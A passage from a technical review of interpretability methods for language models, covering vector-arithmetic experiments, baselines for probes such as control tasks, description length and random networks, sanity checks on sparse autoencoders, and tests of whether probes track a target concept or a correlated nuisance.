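How much the missing control matters depends on the concept. For gender or language, a researcher may need only a direction that separates two classes of words. Park and colleagues showed that their French–Spanish direction, estimated from single words, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not. When they added a male–female vector to the model's final activation after "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen". These results don't require "queen" to be the particular partner of "king", but a relation such as "capital of" does depend on the partner, so the missing control could change the conclusion in that case.

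The pair test also covers only some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the test needs pairs of single tokens, which truthfulness doesn't have, and that one pair can fit several concepts. Some concepts also have no clear opposite, and Lee and colleagues give the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. Park et al. extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

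Angles between unembedding vectors depend on the choice of coordinates, and Park and colleagues show that the model's predictions are compatible with many choices. Exactly parallel offsets stay parallel in all of them, but an average cosine of .3 could rise or fall. The researchers therefore measured angles with their causal inner product, estimated from the covariance of the vocabulary's vectors, and found that most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. This objection weakens the perpendicular angles as evidence but does not affect the agreement within each concept. The choice of coordinates matters even more inside the attention mechanism. Yao and colleagues prove that for the vectors a standard attention head compares (queries and keys),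 no fixed inner product gives angles that depend only on the function the model computes.

### Arithmetic with the inputs left in

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) ran the closest counterpart to the original analogies in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They gave Llama-2-7b phrases such as "She travelled to Athens", recorded the activation of the last word, and checked whether "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" was closest to "Beijing". Accuracy was 47 percent with the raw activations. It rose to 80 percent when they multiplied each activation by a matrix built from the weights of 80 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. These 80 heads copy the meanings of words, so the matrix keeps mostly information about meaning. Heads that copy exact spelling worked better for changes such as "code" to "coding".

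Feucht and colleagues kept the input words among the possible answers, and when their method failed, it often returned one of them. This made their test much harder than the ones behind the early scores, because a method that ignored the offset would return "China" and score zero. A matrix built from all the attention heads did worse than theirs on most tasks, so the improvement came largely from the choice of heads.

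However, the only candidate answers were the words in the task itself, which for capitals are countries and their capitals. If "China" is closer to "Beijing" than to the other capitals, a general shift from countries towards capitals could be enough to find the right answer. Feucht and colleagues did not test shuffled pairs, which would be easy to do by replacing "Athens" minus "Greece" with "Athens" minus "Japan". If accuracy stayed near 80 percent, the success would come from the shift between classes. A large drop would be evidence that the pairing matters.

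*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether a language model itself does such arithmetic. The paper studies GPT2-Medium, a small model with 24 layers, by converting its activation at each layer into a prediction of the next word. When the prompt asked for the capital of Poland, the leading prediction was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. Layer 19's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, caused the change by adding a vector.

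They saved this vector and substituted it for the feed-forward outputs in the last six layers while the model read a meaningless repeated phrase, "table mug free China". The phrase led the model to predict "China" and contained no hint about capitals. With the saved vector, the right capital became the top prediction for 21.3 percent of countries. A similar vector for capital letters succeeded in 53.5 percent of cases, and one for the past tense in 7.8 percent.

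This experiment did not exclude the input word from the possible answers, and in the most common failure the vector had no real effect, usually leaving the input word ranked first. But the right capital typically ranked about tenth out of some 50,000 tokens even before the intervention, and about third afterwards. As with word vectors, much of the result came from the country and its capital already being close. The experiment compared the modified model with the unmodified one, so it doesn't show how far an equally long vector from another task would have moved the answer. One error, "Vienna" as the capital of Armenia, suggests that the vector partly promotes capitals in general.

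Merullo and colleagues ran a stronger check for capital letters, using a task that involved naming the colours of objects. With the feed-forward networks in the top third of the model removed, accuracy was 4.5 percent. Adding the vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5 percent, while subtracting it gave 0 percent, so the vector's direction mattered. In GPT-J, a larger model, the method worked well for capital letters but weakly for the other two tasks. It also appeared to apply only to one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals. They found no sign of the same process for many-to-one relations, such as people and their nationalities.

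### Vectors that start a task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues used shuffled pairs in the model's prompts, but not as a control for the vector. They gave GPT-J prompts with ten examples of a task, such as words and their antonyms, but mixed up the answers so that the examples no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average from correct prompts. They chose the ten heads that did most to restore the right answers across many tasks, and added up those heads' average outputs for a given task to get its "function vector".

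Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, counting only questions that GPT-J could answer when given ten examples. When the prompt contained mixed-up examples, the vector raised accuracy from 39.1 to 90.8 percent. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy without examples rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. The model could answer with any word, including the input.

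Todd and colleagues argue that this result does not come from a constant offset between words, though it may look that way. If the same offset v led from every word to its antonym, then "big" + v = "small" and "small" + v = "big". That would make 2v = 0, so "big" and "small" would have to be the same vector. Yet one function vector produces antonyms in both directions. It also has almost no effect when added in the last layers, where a true offset between words should work as well as in any other layer. The vector seems to start a computation in the middle layers that finds the answer.

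Todd and colleagues also checked how much of the effect came from making a class of words more likely. They built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 output words as the originals. With the substitutes, accuracy fell from 48.2 to 4.8 percent for antonyms, but only from 83.2 to 58.1 percent for capitals. As with word vectors, favouring a class of words, here capitals like "Moscow" and "Paris", could reproduce much of the result without capturing the relation between the words in each pair.

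They did find a kind of arithmetic between tasks. In one experiment, they added the vector for copying the last item in a list to the vector for naming the capital of the first country, then subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The result should make the model name the capital of the last country. The model did so 60 percent of the time, against 15 percent with a function vector extracted directly from that task and 32 percent with ordinary ten-example prompting. For translating the last word into French, the same method scored 6 percent, against 45 percent for prompting. The comparison lacks an equivalent of Linzen's baselines, which would be the score when only one of the two added vectors is used, so we can't tell how much each part of the sum contributed.

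### A shuffled control in newer models

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, came closer to the control that the other studies lack. They tested six models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, on tasks such as antonyms and capitals, with five worked examples in each prompt. They reduced the activations to 30 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. For each component, they tried to predict the answer's value from those of the question word and the separator, the colon just before the answer:

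answer = α × question + β × separator + γ

They measured the fit by R², the share of variation in the answers that the formula accounts for. The average of the three best values ranged from .65 to .99, depending on the model and task. When they shuffled the answers, this average fell to .01 or .02. The constant γ absorbs the average position of the answers, so a gap between two classes of words cannot by itself produce a high R², though it can produce a high average cosine.

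A good fit still does not establish a constant offset, since α and β can take any value. The model also predicts the answer at the colon, so the activation there may already contain the answer that the formula is supposed to compute, which would explain the fit more simply than vector algebra does. Reporting the fit separately with the question word and with the colon would help rule this out.

Lee and Vijayan also changed the colon's activation along the three best-fitting components. The three older models gave a different answer in at least 96 percent of cases, compared with at most 25 percent for a control that made equally large changes along the worst-fitting components. Gemma 3 was less consistent. Its answers changed in 72 percent of cases for capitals but only 9 percent for products and companies, compared with 6 percent for the control on products and companies. These results show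 that the components often matter to the output. To show that the model solves the task by adding vectors, the researchers would have to use the formula to predict the new answer for each change and check that the model gave it.

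## Baselines for a probe: random labels and untrained networks

Shuffled word pairs show how much of an analogy result doesn't depend on the pairing. Probes need similar baselines, because a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Researchers train it on thousands of labelled examples, so it may memorise which words go with which labels. They can measure this by training it on random labels instead. The text also contains clues to the correct labels, and even a network with random weights passes many of them on. To measure how much these clues contribute, researchers train the probe on representations from an untrained network.

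### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random-label test, which they call a control task. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 with a layer of word vectors and two further layers that combine each word with its context. The probe had to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They built the control task as follows:

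1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Give each word one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often so that the random tags are about as frequent as the real ones.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with its random tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb everywhere.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

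The random tags follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. It can only guess the tag of a word that wasn't in the training data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
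| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer, which lets the probe compute non-linear combinations of its inputs, improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so most of the extra capacity was useful only for memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Even the linear probe, with about a thousand weights for each of the 45 tags, had enough capacity to learn 71.2 percent of the random tags.

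Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but not that it did. Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear probes with those of ten probes that had a hidden layer. The hidden-layer probes more often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that these probes detected the plural ending and the company name separately and combined them themselves, although the network might not distinguish plural names from singular ones.

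A probe can also have low selectivity when it finds something real. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control version, each word had one fixed answer, which was the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A simple probe scored 89.0 percent on the real task and a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 percent, but selectivity fell from 6.6 to −0.7. The 3.3-point gain may come from grammatical information that the simpler probe could not extract, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer the larger probe here.

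### Which layer represents parts of speech better?

Several studies had found that probes predicted parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. With selectivity, the order reversed. The results for the linear probe were:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
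| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well just by identifying the word. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is easier in layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors. Layer 2 beats the untrained layer by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but this gap may understate what ELMo's training contributed. Words are much harder to identify from layer 2, so the probe must get some of its accuracy there from another source.

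The reversal does not prove that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. A layer that represents them equally well could have higher selectivity if it blurred the differences between individual words, because a probe on it would do worse on random tags. Hewitt and Liang present their explanation as an alternative hypothesis, and the numbers don't support a stronger claim.

### The information argument

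Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole approach. People often describe probing as measuring how much information a network has about a property. The standard measure of this is mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations R. They prove that the activations contain exactly as much information about the tag as the sentence S does. The proof has two steps:

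1. The network computes R from S by a fixed procedure. Processing data can lose information about T but never add any, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
2. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could work back from R to S. That is also a fixed procedure, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).

The two quantities must therefore be equal. The same argument applies to an untrained network, as long as it gives different sentences different activations, so mutual information cannot measure what training has added.

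Pimentel and colleagues also reject the preference for simple probes. A probe's average error in bits, H_q(T | R), is never smaller than the true remaining uncertainty, so H(T) − H_q(T | R) never overestimates the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the closest estimate, whatever the probe's size. They add that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a lot of memorising. As for the errors on names like "Environmental Systems Co.", they consider the larger probe the better guide because it made fewer mistakes overall.

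In place of random labels, they propose a control function, which removes something from the activations. In their experiments it removed the context, replacing each activation with a vector that depended only on the word. The gain is the information lost in the process:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)), where c is the control function.

They compared the multilingual version of BERT, a language model from Google, with fastText word vectors in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about parts of speech was 3.61 bits. Probes reduced it to 0.23 bits using BERT's activations and 0.39 bits using the word vectors, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the total. BERT did better than the word vectors in only five of the languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. A negative gain is impossible in theory, but estimates can be negative because the probes learn from limited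 data. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT's gain was positive in every language but never more than 12 percent. A probe for parts of speech is therefore a weak test of what a network does with context.

The theorem is correct, but most researchers want to know whether a concept is linearly readable, which depends on how easily a simple calculation can recover it. That can differ greatly between two networks with the same mutual information, just as a well-encrypted message contains the same information as the original but cannot be read without the key. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that researchers define and measure "ease of extraction". *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also shows that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways of choosing a probe, so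 the dispute over which control to use is smaller than it looks.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

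If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. With 45 equally likely tags this is about 5.5 bits. It falls to 1 bit if the probe gives the right tag a probability of 0.5, and to 0.04 bits at 0.97. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where K is the number of classes, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of step i, pᵢ is the probe trained on those labels, and the sum runs over all blocks after the first. Voita and Titov started with 0.1 percent of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. If the activations make a property easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the total is short. If the probe has to memorise each word separately, every new word is expensive.

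They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers, and counted the word vectors as layer 0:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

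At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A word has the same vector there in every sentence, so the vector doesn't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb, while the random tag for "love" never changes. Description length still separated the two tasks, because the random tags took far more data to learn. Across ten probes of different sizes, accuracy at layer 0 gave a misleading comparison in eight cases, and description length in none.

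Voita and Titov also used a second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels, and removes units that the probe does not need. At layer 1 of the network, the probe's two hidden layers began with 1,000 units each. The probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of them, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang chose the size of their probes by hand, which this method makes unnecessary.

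Layer 1 is better than layer 2 by description length, at 96 kilobits against 115, but layer 2 is better by selectivity. The two rankings disagree because selectivity compares the real tags with random ones, not because it uses accuracy instead of bits. If we make the same comparison with description length, by subtracting the length for the real tags from the length for the random ones, the difference is 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, so layer 2 is again better. A claim that one layer represents a property "better" therefore needs to specify whether it means that a probe learns the real tags more easily from that layer, or that the gap in ease between real and random tags is larger there.

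### Random-label accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, because the network has never seen the random tags. If so, a probe should do about equally well on random tags whichever network supplies the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2 by resetting its parameters to random values. They used two ordinary probes and a method with no separate classifier, in which they trained vectors to place before the input so that GPT-2 itself would answer with the right tag.

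| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on the random tags fell by 13 points for the linear probe and 67 points for prompting when the random network replaced the trained one. This accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity subtracts part of what training has achieved. Which method looks best also depends on the baseline. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network (19.8 points, against 40.8 for the linear probe), but it learns almost nothing from the random network. Always choosing the most common tag would score 12.6 percent on the real task.

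Training GPT-2 made arbitrary word labels easier for a probe to learn, whereas training ELMo made them slightly harder. The experiments differ in several ways, but one probable reason for the opposite results is that Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, while the untrained layer in Hewitt and Liang's comparison still received ELMo's trained word vectors.

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks have a more basic limit. They suit properties of words, and it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Suppose we give random labels to a set of true and false statements, each of which appears only once. Nothing the probe memorises will help with the held-out statements, so any probe will score about 50 percent on them. Selectivity is then just the probe's accuracy on the true labels minus 50 points, which adds no information.

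Researchers still use control tasks for properties of words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked the selectivity of linear probes for 12 properties over 19 stages in the training of two models from the open Pythia family. They extended control tasks to pairs and triples of words and to numerical targets, such as how likely a word is to follow the previous one. An untrained network is the more useful comparison for truthfulness, sentiment and other properties of whole texts.

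### Testing a probe against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, later revised) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The AI equivalent is a method that finds a concept in a network that cannot have learned it.

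The test works as follows:

1. Train a probe on the trained network and record its score.
2. Randomise the network's weights, train a new probe on the new activations with the same examples and labels, and record that score. Repeat this for B random networks.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network, so p can never be zero. With 100 random networks, p is 1/101, or 0.0099, if none matches the trained network, 0.0495 if four do, and 0.0594 if five do. A result is therefore significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only if at most four random networks match the trained one.

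One experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. A linear probe on each layer of BERT predicted from the average activation whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probe beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but its results at each layer were indistinguishable from those for the 100 random networks. A random network gives each word an arbitrary vector, but roughly the same one each time, so the average activation still reflects which words a sentence contains. The probe can then learn from the labels that "awful" is bad and "wonderful" is good.

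The result shows that beating random guessing, even by a lot, is not evidence that a network has learned the concept. It does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, because the later layers did improve relative to the random networks and might have passed the test with more examples.

In a similar part-of-speech test on 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after random processing.

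How much better a probe does on a trained network than on a random one depends on the property. Voita and Titov tested this with a version of ELMo that kept its trained word vectors but had random layers above them. Encoding part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits using the word vectors alone, 294 using the first random layer and 192 using the first trained layer. The random layer thus achieved 62 percent of the trained layer's saving, apparently just by mixing in information from neighbouring words. For types of phrase, such as noun phrases, the figures were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kilobits, so the random layer achieved only 12 percent of the saving. Success at labelling phrases is therefore better evidence of what a network has learned than success at labelling parts of speech.

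### How many random networks are enough?

BERT has twelve layers, and a researcher who tests all of them has twelve chances to find something by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold would be 46 percent. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 12 = 0.0042

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 0.0099, which is above the threshold of 0.05/12 (about 0.0042), so no layer can pass, however good its probe is. Reaching the threshold requires 1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05/12, where B is the number of random networks, so B must be at least 239. With 239 networks, a layer still fails if a single random network matches the trained one. Allowing one match takes 479 random networks.

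The finding about BERT's middle layers therefore holds for each layer separately, but 100 random networks are too few to establish it after a Bonferroni correction for twelve layers. A researcher who can't run the 239 that the correction requires could do one test instead of twelve, by putting all the layers' scores on a common scale and comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network. Because this is a single test, 19 random networks are enough to reach p = 0.05. The computation is usually modest, since the researcher doesn't have to train the random networks, only run the text through them and fit the probes.

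### Maps inside language models

The most striking probes of the past few years produced maps. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and recorded the activation of each name's last token. They then fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude by ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

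W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here A contains the activations, Y contains the true coordinates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On held-out places, the linear probe for the largest model (70 billion parameters) accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates, an R² of 0.911. A non-linear probe did only slightly better, at 0.926. For places in New York City, the linear probe's R² was 0.359.

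Gurnee and Tegmark themselves described how such a map could be misleading. Suppose the model has no coordinates, only a separate direction for each country. The probe could learn to map each direction to that country's coordinates. It would then place every French town in the centre of France and still have a high R², because most of the variation in the world's coordinates is between countries. The model would represent which country each town is in, but the geography would come from the probe's training labels.

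To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the share of all places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so random predictions would score 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for countries missing from the probe's training data. The probe tended to place a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They take this as weak evidence that the model has some spatial features of its own, while the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. A hierarchy of features for continents and regions could produce the same pattern. Probes for time generalised better. Leaving out a whole century raised the error for historical figures' death dates only from 0.115 to 0.119.

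A control task could separate these explanations further. A researcher could move each country to a random position on the map, keeping the arrangement of places within it, and retrain the probe. If R² stayed almost as high, the probe could learn any arrangement of countries, and its accuracy on the real map would be little evidence about the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the random-network test to the same places, using Pythia-160m, a model more than 400 times smaller. This time the 100 random networks kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above. The word vectors alone, averaged over the tokens of each name, gave an R² of about 0.45. Names contain clues to location, such as "San" or "-ville". After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors, and by the end of the model they scored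 about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

So the trained layers add some spatial information. The difference is small, but random networks vary so little that it is far too large to be luck. Most of what the probe read from this model was already in its word vectors. We can't subtract 0.45 from the 0.911 for Llama-2, because the models differ greatly in size and Gurnee and Tegmark used only the last token of each name. Finding the baseline for Llama-2 would require running the same test on it.

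Baselines become more important as probes become more flexible. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reused Gurnee and Tegmark's data to look for curves and surfaces in Llama-2-7b. It described time with splines that have 280 knots, the points where pieces of a curve join. A method this flexible can find more kinds of structure in a trained network, and potentially in a random one too.

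### What each comparison rules out

Each baseline answers a different question, so a probe can pass one and fail another.

| Baseline | What a clearly better score rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, or always choosing the most common label | The activations contain nothing useful | The probe memorised words, or any network would do |
| A random label for each word | The probe only memorised a label for each word | An untrained network would do as well |
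| A network with all its weights random | The words and the architecture are enough | The trained word vectors are enough without the later layers |
| Random layers on top of trained word vectors | The word vectors are enough, even after random mixing | The trained layers added a different concept that is correlated with the target |
| A checkpoint from early in training | The first part of training is enough | The later gain comes from a correlated concept |

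The Pythia experiment randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors, so it measures only what training adds in the later layers. Measuring the effect of all the training would require randomising the word vectors too.

Randomly rotating the activations, which the Dead Salmons paper recommends as a baseline that needs little compute, is useless for linear probes. The probe's weights can rotate in the same way, so every rotated version performs exactly as well as the original and the p-value is always 1. The rotation is a sensible null for claims about individual neurons, because those claims depend on the choice of axes.

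No baseline in the table can show that the probe detects the intended concept rather than a correlated one, or that the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The untrained-network baseline also applies to sparse autoencoders, which, unlike probes, don't use labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to autoencoders trained on several randomized versions of those models. Some versions replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, while others kept the trained word vectors.

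They scored the results with a common automated method. A language model reads examples of text in which a dictionary entry is active and writes a description of the entry. Then, using only that description, it judges which new examples have the right words marked. In the largest model, the random versions had an AUROC similar to the trained version's, but the gap was wider in the smallest models.

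In the random networks, a dictionary entry tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which is easy to describe accurately. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. The score measures only how well a description fits, so an entry doesn't score higher for being more abstract. Heap and colleagues also replaced the word vectors with fresh random noise at every position, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector. The descriptions were then hardly better than chance, which supports this explanation.

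They do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They cite an earlier study of chess that found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that the difference comes from the data, since rare words often correspond to rare concepts, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the network. In one version, the dictionary directions were fixed at random values, and in another they could move only slightly from random starting points. On activations from Gemma and Llama models, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. When the researchers used a few dictionary entries as a probe, the baselines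 scored 0.69 and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72.

However, the version with limited movement is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A turn that size can bring any direction to a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. Close scores for this version therefore do not prove that the trained directions are arbitrary.

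The stronger evidence comes from artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The best recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nearly every rare feature.

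## Checking that a probe measures the named concept and not a correlated one

A probe can far outperform controls that use random labels or untrained networks and still measure something other than the concept it is named after. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary scores. Let T be 1 for texts that have the target concept and 0 for the rest. Let N be 1 for texts that have a nuisance attribute, which is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it, and 0 for the rest. The first score is T and the second is T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1.

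Suppose one probe scores a text 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and a second probe gives the same score plus 0.6 if a nuisance feature is present. Both rank every text with the concept above every text without it, so both have an AUROC of 1, and AUROC on held-out examples cannot distinguish them. We can distinguish them by editing a text so that only the nuisance changes. The first score stays the same, while the second moves by 0.6, which is 60 percent as much as it moves when only the concept changes.

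### Edits that change only the nuisance

Klein looked for the same problem in real probes on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four target-nuisance pairs. In restaurant reviews, the target was the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. In Amazon reviews, the target was negative sentiment, and the nuisance was either negation ("not", "never") or the first person ("I", "my").

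For each pair, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes that differed in layer and fitting method. The training sets varied in how often the target and nuisance agreed, from 50 percent of examples (no correlation) to 90 percent. Klein then edited only the nuisance. In the biographies, for example, a language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted, which were 93 percent of those to the biographies but 41 percent of those to the restaurant reviews. Klein also made placebo edits, replacing neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much the scores changed when neither attribute did.

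Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score divided by the gap between the two classes' average scores. It is 0 if the edits have no net effect and 1 if they move the score as far as a change of class would. When gender and occupation agreed in 90 percent of the training data, 65 of the Qwen probes for surgeons and nurses were statistically equivalent in AUROC to the best one, which scored .998. But changing the gender shifted their scores by .09 to .42 of the class gap, while the median shift from placebo edits was .01 to .06. The 90 percent agreement is realistic, because 85 percent of the surgeons in the original data were men and 91 percent of the nurses were women.

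The table gives the shifts for Qwen with 90 percent agreement. Its last three columns compare ways of choosing a probe.

| Target / nuisance | Range among equally accurate probes | Highest AUROC | Conflict test | Conflict test, with erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | .54–.83 | .69 | .54 | .34 |
| Surgeon or nurse / gender | .09–.42 | .22 | .13 | .03 |
| Negative review / first person | .11–.22 | .17 | .11 | .07 |
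| Negative review / negation | .03–.12 | .04 | .04 | .00 |

A feature's correlation with sentiment in the probe's training data mattered more than its correlation in ordinary text. In natural Amazon reviews, negation appears in 64 percent of the negative ones and 30 percent of the positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. But when the training data gave both features the same correlation with sentiment, the probes became more sensitive to the first person. A researcher therefore has to look for accidental correlations in the dataset as well as plausible ones in the world.

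The most direct remedy is to train on data in which the target and nuisance are uncorrelated. This brought the net shift of the best probes to within .08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon pairs. It worked less well for the restaurant reviews, where shifts of up to .28 remained in Qwen. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. For these reviews the median net shift was .07, but the median size of the shifts, ignoring their sign, was .25. Klein attributes part of this to the directions for food and service having a cosine of .65 to .83, which means that moving an activation along one also moves it some way along the other.

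If balanced training data isn't available, a researcher can choose among probes with a conflict test, which calculates AUROC only on examples where the usual correlation is reversed, such as female surgeons and male nurses. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. Suppose a probe's score is T + 0.6N, where T is the target and N is the nuisance, each 0 or 1. Without noise, it would get a perfect AUROC on the conflict test. But the gap between the classes is only 0.4 on these examples, compared with 1.6 when the target and nuisance agree, so noise in real data causes many more mistakes. The test can't replace ordinary accuracy, because a score of −N, which doesn't depend on the target, would also get a perfect AUROC.

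Another remedy is to train the probe after removing from the activations the directions that separate the nuisance classes within each target class. The last column of the table includes these "erased" probes among the candidates. Across both models, choosing probes by the conflict test reduced AUROC by at most .012 on average, or .007 with the erased probes included. For the biographies, AUROC fell by .002 and gender sensitivity fell from .22 to .03.

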